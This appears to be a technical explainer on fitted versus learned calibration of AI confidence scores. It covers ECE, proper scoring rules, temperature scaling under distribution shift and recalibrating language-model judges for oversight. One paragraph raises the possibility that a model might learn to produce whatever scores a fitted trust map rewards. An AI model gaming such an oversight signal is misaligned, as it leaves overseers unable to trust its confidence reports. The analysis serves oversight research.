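# Can an overseer trust calibration that was fitted after training rather than learned?

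## What calibration is and the two ways of obtaining it

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to predictions and how often those predictions are right. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on about 80% of the days to which it gave an 80% chance of rain, and if an AI system is calibrated, about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Meteorologists studied calibration long before computer scientists did. It became a busy topic in machine learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) reported that neural networks had become more accurate over the years but also overconfident.

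The overseer is the person or system that decides from an answer and its confidence whether to accept, check or reject the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. One attaches low confidence to its errors, and the other attaches the same confidence to everything. The first is more useful. The paper attributes the difference to calibration, which is only partly right, because a model with 90% accuracy that attaches 0.9 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives the overseer no way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. An overseer wants confidence that matches how often the answers are right, and also confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Treating these two properties as one causes a good deal of confusion.

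Calibration can be fitted after training or learned during it. In fitted (or post-hoc) calibration, an engineer uses labelled examples to estimate a correction to a finished model's outputs, without changing its weights. In learned calibration, the model's confidence comes to match its accuracy during training, either as a by-product or because the developer rewarded accurate reports of confidence. An overseer who sees only a confidence of 0.8 cannot tell which method produced it.

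### Confidence and the reliability diagram

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that goes with an answer. For an image classifier, it is usually the largest of the class probabilities that the network computes. For a language model, it can be the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the answer, or verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes out as text. Users also read hedges and refusals as signs of doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbalized confidence is not, or the reverse.

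Write $\hat Y$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

The condition applies to groups of answers, so it can't be checked on a single answer. It also depends on which questions the model receives, because the probability on the left is taken over those questions. The same model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on tax law.

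Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains one of the earliest such comparisons, a table of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was 0.80 or more, it rained half the time, and when it was under 0.20, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts were informative, but the highest ones were much too confident. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale, which amounts to fitted calibration.

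### The measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 and 80 are right, its ECE is 0.15. Lower is better. The value depends on the choice of bins, which evaluators rarely justify.

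Two other measures work answer by answer. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Lower is again better. Log loss is far harsher on confident errors, and a single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes it infinite.

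Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she really holds. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put it in terms of rewards. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected reward for stating $P$ when the outcomes follow $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. For the Brier score one line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the stated chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

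$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance $|p - y|$ instead of the square, the expected penalty is $q + p(1-2q)$, which is linear in $p$, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 minimizes it by stating 1.

The last measure, AUROC, concerns only the separation of right answers from wrong ones, or discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

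$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $p^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. But the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The AUROC is 0.5, since every comparison between a rainy day and a dry day is a tie.

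Brier worked through this case with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these scores are twice what the formula above would give.) The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 1. In their account, a good forecaster makes forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

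The same trick works on modern systems. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a popular image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced all its confidence scores with one constant, its accuracy on a calibration set of 10,000 images. On 40,000 test images, the constant had an ECE of 0.18%, against 9.42% for the original scores and 2.59% for temperature scaling, a respectable fitted correction. The useless method easily won on the most widely reported measure, and accuracy did not change because the predicted classes were the same. The constant did worse than temperature scaling on the proper scores: its log loss was 1.45 against 0.57, and its Brier score was 0.275 against 0.220.

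Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that the problem is not limited to one metric. In their example, each event has its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states these probabilities exactly never repeats a number, so an ECE computed separately for each stated value compares each forecast with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning the forecasts weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it. They prove that for every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the error and often lowers it. Their own measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold and combines the squared total error of each group. It is the first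 measure that a forecaster minimizes by stating the true probabilities.

A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of anything an overseer cares about. A proper score alone is also insufficient because it mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a Brier score above zero on uncertain events. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting both, which seems the right minimum.

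### Fitting a correction after training

A fitted map is a function $g$ that takes a raw confidence $p$ and returns a corrected one. The common maps are easiest to write in terms of the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the logit by one positive number $T$:

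$$g_T(p) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right).$$

With $T$ above 1, every confidence moves towards 0.5. With $T$ below 1, every confidence moves away from it. Platt scaling has two parameters,

$$g_{a,b}(p) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr),$$

and contains temperature scaling as the case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. The extra parameter $b$ shifts all the logits up or down together. Isotonic regression drops the curve altogether and looks for the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimizes

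$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(p_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

on the calibration examples. The solution is a staircase. It can follow almost any shape, and the price, as *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes, is high variance when the calibration set is small.

For a classifier with many classes the network computes a logit $z_k$ for each class, and temperature scaling divides them all by $T$ before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

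$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The class with the largest logit still has the largest logit afterwards, so the answers do not change. For temperature and Platt scaling, the engineer normally picks the parameters that minimize log loss on labelled examples the model did not train on. Guo and colleagues found the one-parameter version surprisingly hard to beat. They state that the procedure assumes the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as those met in use.

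A small example shows what the fit does. A model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.95, and 80 of them are right. The odds that go with 0.95 are 19 to 1 and the odds that go with 0.80 are 4 to 1, so the temperature has to satisfy $\ln 19 / T = \ln 4$, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 4} = \frac{2.944}{1.386} \approx 2.12.$$

Every 0.95 now becomes 0.80. The ECE on these answers falls from 0.15 to zero, the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16, and the log loss from 0.64 to 0.50. The Brier score falls by 0.0225, the square of the old 0.15 gap, as derived above.

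The same $T$ applies to every other score. A raw confidence of 0.73 has a logit of 0.995, which becomes 0.468 after division by $T$, giving a corrected confidence of about 0.62. No answer in the calibration set had a confidence of 0.73, so this correction depends entirely on the assumption that the model's overconfidence has the shape of a temperature curve. If answers at 0.73 are in fact right 73% of the time, the correction makes their confidence less accurate. Temperature scaling also leaves a raw 0.5 unchanged regardless of the data, because its logit is zero. Platt scaling can change it, and isotonic regression can change any score, given enough labels.

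### Rank invariance

The fit in the example made the numbers honest on average, yet the 20 wrong answers are no easier to find than before. This is a general fact about such corrections. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(p^{+}) > g(p^{-})$ exactly when $p^{+} > p^{-}$, and the two corrected scores tie exactly when the raw scores did. AUROC depends on nothing except these comparisons, so

$$\text{AUROC}(g(p)) = \text{AUROC}(p).$$

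Temperature scaling a single yes-or-no confidence keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence on any data, including data that look nothing like the calibration set. An overseer who has time to check only the least confident tenth of the answers will therefore check the same ones as before. Scaling can change the decisions of an overseer who uses a fixed cut-off, such as "accept above 0.9", because it can move confidences across the cut-off.

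Preserving the ranking of confidence scores is also no evidence that the probabilities are accurate. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a test on records of AI agents at work that applied five rescalings to one set of confidence scores, including squaring, taking the square root, and squeezing everything into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. AUROC was identical in all five cases by construction, because it depends only on the ranking, which the rescalings preserve. A logarithmic proper score moved by 5.7 nats (the unit of natural-log scores). For a single event that occurs, that is the difference between giving it a probability of 1 and a probability of 0.003.

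Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly. It is non-decreasing but has flat steps, and it creates ties by mapping every score on a step to the same number. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) counts it among the order-preserving maps that leave AUROC unchanged, which is true only if the ties are ignored. The paper's broader claim, that no order-preserving map of a single score can supply discrimination the model lacks, still holds.

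Temperature scaling with three or more classes is the other exception, because the top probability after scaling depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose one image has class probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and a second has 0.58, 0.419 and 0.001. At $T = 2$ the first image's confidence drops to 0.46 and the second's only to 0.53, so the second now ranks higher. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the gains from such re-ranking as real but inherently limited. Better ranking needs new information about the individual answer, for instance from several models that disagree or from the network's hidden layers. A correction that averages over many samples adds this kind of information, so rank invariance does not apply to it.

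### Calibration from training

Learned calibration comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token and is penalized by log loss. Since log loss is proper, the model's best policy is to give each continuation its true probability. Results roughly match this theory: according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models, which have had only pretraining, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training to follow instructions and please human raters tends to make calibration worse, even where accuracy improves. Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

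Developers can also train for calibration directly by rewarding a model's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule or a similar reward. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with reading an accuracy signal from inside the model. Few outsiders can tell how well any of these methods has worked on a commercial system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

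### What an overseer may see

The signals available to an overseer vary by system. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sort them largely by the access they need in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model for its confidence, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. Token probabilities and internal activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) require more access, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed systems do not expose even the probabilities. An auditor, who examines the system itself as well as its answers, may have both.

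One way to use the activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of a frozen model as input and predicts whether the answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for example, sets a probe's estimates beside the probabilities that a forecasting model writes down. A probe reads from inside the model, and for that reason it can seem closer to learned calibration than to a temperature bolted on at the end. Yet somebody fitted it after training, on labelled examples, with the weights left alone. Whether a confidence signal is fitted or learned is one matter, and whether it comes from the outputs or the internals is another:

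| Signal | Fitted after training? | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | Output probabilities |
| Fitted score | Yes | Output probabilities or verbalized confidence |
| Trained self-report | No | Text the model writes |
| Probe reading | Yes | Internal activations |

Training produces the pattern in the activations, but the engineer fits the mapping from that pattern to a probability. Like a temperature, this mapping depends on the labelled examples used to fit it. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), tuning or rescaling an oracle's confidence also requires labelled data.

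### Three kinds of shift

Any fit can go wrong when the data change, which can happen in at least three ways. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, distinguishes these three. The example with $T = 2.12$, where a raw 0.95 becomes 0.80, shows how each change makes the fit wrong.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of a right answer on any given input stays the same. Suppose that half the questions with a raw score of 0.95 in the fitting data are easy and half are hard, and that the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Its average accuracy is 80%, so the fit correctly changes the score to 0.80. If 90% of the new questions at that raw score are hard, accuracy falls to 72% while the corrected score stays at 0.80, even though the model does as well on each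 kind of question as before.

Label shift is a change in the base rate that leaves the spread of scores among right answers, and among wrong ones, the same. If the share of right answers falls from a half to a quarter, the odds of being right at every score fall to a third of what they were. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 3, so the answers marked 0.80 are now right 57% of the time. Every logit is off by the same constant, which Platt scaling can correct through $b$ but a change of temperature cannot correct at every score.

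Conditional shift is a change in the relation between score and correctness. Afrin and Shihab construct a deliberately difficult case. Half the answers have a score of 1/4 and half a score of 3/4, and on the original task the scores are perfectly calibrated. On the new task, the answers scored 1/4 are right three quarters of the time and those scored 3/4 only one quarter of the time. The distribution of scores is the same and overall accuracy is still 50%, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 1/2. An overseer who watches only the scores and the overall accuracy would miss this change, because detecting it requires new correctness labels matched to the scores.

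Fitted scores raise three questions. The first is whether they stay calibrated on new data. The second is whether the model can game them. A fitted map is a fixed rule for turning scores into trust, and the engineer estimated it from scores the model produced before anything depended on them. If a model gains from being trusted, or if its training rewards high marks from a calibrated grader, it may come to produce whatever the map turns into a high number. The third is whether the correction hides the model's miscalibration. If a model assigns 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time, an auditor may want to know that, but after the correction the overseer sees only 0.80. Learned calibration raises the same questions, because a model trained to report its chances of being right also meets unfamiliar data and may also gain from being trusted, and the confidence it states can differ from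 what a probe finds in its activations.

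## Temperature scaling on image classifiers, from clean to corrupted pictures

Temperature scaling became well known for its results on photographs. Image classifiers are well suited to testing fitted calibration because every test picture has a label and engineers can corrupt the pictures by measured amounts to see when the fit stops working.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, fitting a single number, the temperature, reduced a 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced a 152-layer network's ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. The fit used 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second.

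More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, which has about ten thousand parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and left the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 0.255, well above its ECE before calibration. Vector scaling fits one multiplier per class, but these came out nearly equal, so in practice it did the same thing as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

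They also offered an explanation for the overconfidence, though they did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its log loss by raising its confidence. During part of one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse. If training inflates the logits by a roughly common factor, dividing them all by one number is the natural remedy. But the engineer fits that number on pictures like the training images.

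### The same fit on damaged pictures

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted the temperature on clean images and then tested it on damaged ones. They used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They damaged the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, making 80 altered versions of each test set. For comparison, they also averaged the probabilities from ensembles of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

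They ran a similar test on 37 million online advertising records, where the model predicts whether a user clicks. They created the shift by replacing some of the category values in each record with random ones. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions and, for images, the 75th percentile as well.

| Shifted data | No fit | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
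| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, worst quarter above | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On corrupted pictures, temperature scaling still reduced the calibration error, but by much less than on clean ones. In the worst quarter of the ImageNet cases, confidence and accuracy were at least 13 percentage points apart after temperature scaling. The ensembles had less than half that error. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size. A more likely reason is that networks with different starting weights disagree about unfamiliar pictures, and averaging their probabilities then lowers the confidence. Five networks were enough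 for most of the gain.

The advertising data show that results on images don't always generalize. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on these data, and the ensemble had a better Brier score than the plain model but no better ECE.

### Why the reported confidence hardly moves

In the earlier example, a temperature of 2.12 correctly turned a raw confidence of 0.95 into 0.80. Now suppose the model classifies pictures obscured by fog.

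1. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, because the fog hides the details that separate similar classes.
2. The logits barely move. Say the raw confidence slips from 0.95 to 0.94, which takes its logit from 2.94 to 2.75.
3. The correction divides by the same number as before:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.75}{2.12}\right) = \sigma(1.30) \approx 0.79.$$

4. The overseer sees 0.79 on answers that are right half the time. The calibration error has gone from zero to 0.29.

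On foggy pictures, an overseer who accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.75 lets through 50 wrong answers in a hundred, up from 20, though the displayed confidence barely changes. The fit would have stayed calibrated only if the network's raw confidence had fallen to 0.50 along with its accuracy, because this formula turns only a raw 0.50 into 0.50.

Fog is a covariate shift, since a picture of a dog in fog still shows a dog. But a correction that takes only the raw score as input can't distinguish it from a conditional shift, because the accuracy at a given score has changed. A score of about 0.95 corresponded to 80% accuracy on clean pictures but only 50% on foggy ones.

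Without the correction, the error in the example would have been 0.44, so the fit still helped, which agrees with the image results in the table. It helped because it lowered the classifier's confidence, and damage to pictures usually makes a classifier more overconfident. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied were mostly overconfident on clean pictures, so their temperatures were above 1 and would also lower confidence on damaged pictures, even if not far enough. A classifier that is underconfident on clean pictures gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence and adds to the overconfidence from the damage. This may also have happened on the advertising data.

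### Newer classifiers that start out underconfident

Some newer image models are in that position. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), all of which had been pretrained on a much larger image collection before their final training on ImageNet. They fitted four corrections, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, on a tenth of ImageNet's clean validation images. They then tested the corrections on the remaining clean images, on 95 damaged versions (19 kinds of damage at five strengths) and on two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer pictures collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 pictures selected because a ResNet gets them wrong.

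On clean pictures, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling easily corrected this, lowering ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

Without temperature scaling, the older models' ECE rose steadily as the pictures became more corrupted, as expected. The newer models' ECE fell, because they started out underconfident and the corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-V2, where ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original pictures for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

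Fitting the temperature on clean pictures removes this margin before the pictures are corrupted. Suppose a model gives 0.77 confidence to answers that are right 86% of the time, roughly as ConvNeXt does on clean pictures. A fitted temperature of 0.67 raises the confidence the overseer sees to 0.86. If corruption then lowers accuracy to 70% and raw confidence to 0.72, the raw score is only 0.02 too high, but the corrected score is 0.81, which is 0.11 too high.

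Hekler and colleagues found this pattern most clearly in EVA. At the two mildest strengths of damage, the corrections still improved the newer models' calibration considerably. At the fourth strength, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 higher than it was without any correction, and at the fifth, 0.034 higher. The other three corrections also raised it at both strengths. EVA's calibration got worse with correction even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly gentle shift. The corrections improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, while ResNet and the Vision Transformer benefited on both. No correction changed the Swin Transformer's calibration much on any data.

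Correction methods more flexible than temperature scaling were no more robust to corruption. Isotonic regression and a spline method worked best on clean pictures, but their lead shrank as the corruption grew, and temperature scaling beat both on the Vision Transformer at the strongest level.

After correction, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as how its scores were corrected. That advantage did not fully carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and damaged the test images, calibration error rose with the error rate, as it does in older models. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures. If they are right, an engineer can't assume the same robustness in a field where such pictures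 are scarce.

### Satellite images under cloud

The most severe failure occurred on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline without learned features. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features and fitted a temperature on 400 clean images. They then corrupted images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

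On clean images, the satellite and general encoders performed similarly, with average accuracies of 85% and 84% and average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third strength of cloud, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the general ones. Temperature scaling raised these ECEs slightly, to 0.403 and 0.251.

The correction substantially changed the errors of individual encoders, in both directions, which these averages do not show. It lowered the error of one satellite encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066 and raised that of another, DOFA, by 0.043. This would be expected if some encoders were overconfident on clean images, giving a fitted temperature above 1, and others were underconfident, giving one below 1. If so, whether the correction helps on cloudy images depends on a small bias on clear images that is unrelated to clouds.

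Ensembles helped only a little. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five linear classifiers for each encoder, which reduced the satellite encoders' average error of 0.40 by about 0.04 at the third strength of cloud. The effect varied widely between encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, the ensemble lowered OLMo-Base's error by 0.182 but raised Prithvi's by 0.027. Ensembles helped much more in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, probably because they trained ten complete networks. Five classifiers on top of one frozen encoder all receive the same features, so they will tend to agree even when those features are misleading.

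The third remedy was a Gaussian-process head, which replaces the linear classifier with a distribution over possible classifiers and assigns lower confidence where they differ. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud at comparable accuracy. But it tripled the error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, and took more tuning and computation to train. It could therefore suit a system that works mostly in bad weather, but not one that works mostly in other conditions.

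The study also has evidence on the second step of the worked example, in which the logits barely move. Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of an encoder's features was before and after damage, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The satellite encoders averaged about 0.82, and those trained on ordinary photographs about 0.61. In the satellite encoders, confidence was almost unrelated to how far an image's features had moved (a correlation of −0.07, against −0.17 for the others). For 14% of the satellite encoders' test images, the features moved unusually far and the answer was wrong with confidence above 0.9, against 6% for the others. The satellite encoders' features changed relatively little under damage and their confidence changed even less, but the answers still became wrong.

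This is a correlation across a small number of encoders that also differ in size and design, and the clouds were synthetic. The encoder Panopticon is a clear exception. Its features were nearly as stable as the satellite average, at 0.79, yet only 3% of its images fell into the overconfident group, the lowest share of any encoder. Stable features may therefore contribute to overconfidence, but they don't guarantee it.

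Heavy cloud also made the ranking of the answers by confidence less reliable. On clean images, sending the least confident tenth of answers to a human reviewer raised accuracy on the rest. As the cloud got heavier, this gain shrank to about zero, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it barely changes the order of the confidences.

### Allowing for the shift in advance

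In all these tests the engineer fitted the correction on clean pictures only. With labelled pictures from the new setting, the engineer could refit, but often there are none. One alternative is to damage the calibration pictures and fit on those. This needs no new labels, because a fogged picture keeps the label of the original, but it does need a good guess about the kind, strength and frequency of the damage to come.

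The guess may be only partly right. Suppose the engineer fits one temperature on an even mixture of clear pictures, with 80% accuracy, and fogged ones, with 50%. The raw scores of the two groups are almost the same, 0.95 and 0.94, so a single temperature lowers both by about the same amount. Average accuracy is 65%, the fitted temperature is about 4.6, and the overseer sees a score of about 0.65 on every picture. The fogged pictures' scores are now 0.15 too high instead of 0.29, but the clear pictures' scores, which were exactly right before, are 0.15 too low. If the camera then works in clear weather all year, the engineer has made the system worse. The Gaussian-process head involved a similar trade-off.

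A single temperature can't suit both groups, but each picture can have its own. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) uses a small additional network to predict each picture's temperature. The network takes the classifier's features for a picture, computes how typical they are of each class, and predicts a temperature from these values. The temperature tends to be low for a picture near the centre of a class and high for one that lies between classes or far from all of them. Training the network requires clean labelled pictures that the classifier has not seen, usually takes under a minute, and does not change the classifier.

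The table shows the ECE of a 50-layer network on damaged versions of the two CIFAR test sets.

| Test pictures | No fit | One temperature | One per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 0.185 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 0.243 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

Most of the improvement came from the single temperature. The additional gain on CIFAR-10 was about as large as the variation between training runs, and there was almost none on CIFAR-100. The remaining error of 0.109 was nearly ten times the 0.011 that the method reached on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

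Because this method sets a different temperature for each picture, it can reorder the confidences and so help an overseer find the errors, an advantage that a single temperature lacks. The effect was small. On a measure of how well confidence identifies the pictures to reject, the same kind of network on a harder data set scored 79.8 out of 100 without a fit, 79.6 with a single temperature and 81.3 with this method.

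Joy and colleagues also tried ensembles. Without any fitting, an ensemble had an ECE of 0.140 on corrupted CIFAR-10, slightly worse than a single network with one temperature. With per-picture temperatures, the ensemble's ECE was 0.092, the lowest of the set, though they ran it only once. Averaging and fitting seem to work better together than either does alone.

The engineer can use this method without knowing what damage to expect, but it assumes that the damage changes a picture's features, as Joy and colleagues state. If a foggy picture has nearly the same features as a clear one, it gets nearly the same temperature, and the outcome is the same as in the worked example. The satellite encoders with the most stable features come close to violating this assumption, so per-picture temperatures would probably help them little.

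The other option is to prevent overconfidence during training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated at around the 60th of 200 passes through its training data, and that later passes added a little accuracy and a lot of overconfidence. This fits the explanation Guo and colleagues gave nine years earlier. Xie and colleagues save a copy of the network at the early stage, then penalize the final network for moving away from the copy's predictions and from the class structure in its features. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, this reduced the ECE from 0.034 to 0.005 at the same accuracy.

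On pictures damaged at every strength tested, the network had a lower ECE than networks trained with most of the other methods tried. The experiment did not include a comparison with temperature scaling, so it does not show whether calibration learned in training holds up better on damaged pictures than calibration from a fitted temperature.

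## Recalibrating a language-model judge for a new task

Overseers also have to calibrate their own tools. When people can't read every answer, developers often use a judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, and accept the answers that score high enough. An engineer can fit a correction to the judge's scores on a task with known right answers. If the engineer then uses the judge on a task without known right answers, they have to decide whether to keep the correction.

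Afrin and Shihab measured what happens when the engineer keeps it. Their eight tasks included school mathematics, yes-or-no questions, summaries of conversations and short programs, with 40 questions per task. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters answered the questions, and mostly automatic rules, such as running the programs, determined which answers were right. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then wrote a score between 0 and 1. The first eight judges were open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Four more open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later scored the same answers.

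For each judge and task, 24 questions were used to fit a correction, and the other 16 served as a small labelled sample. A transfer applies a correction fitted on one task's 24 questions to another task's 24. Eight tasks make 56 ordered pairs, so thirteen judges give 728 transfers. The eight smaller judges also scored a second small model's answers, which adds 448 transfers, for a total of 1,176.

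### How the corrections transferred

The table covers the eight smaller judges. The third and fourth columns cover the first model's answers, and the last column covers the second model's. A negative change is an improvement. A transfer counts as harmed if the corrected scores had a worse Brier score on the new task than the raw scores.

| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers harmed | Change, second model |
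|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 |
| Platt | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 |
| Isotonic | 24 from one other task | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 |
| Temperature | 168 from seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 |

These gains are large because the raw scores were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while a judge that always wrote 0.5 would get 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted on another task lowered the average to about 0.267, still worse than always writing 0.5. The sixteen labels from the new task lowered it to about 0.243, barely better. The judges also had an AUROC of only 0.61, even though they could see a reference answer, and temperature scaling can't improve that because it doesn't change the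 order of the scores. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the judges' overconfidence.

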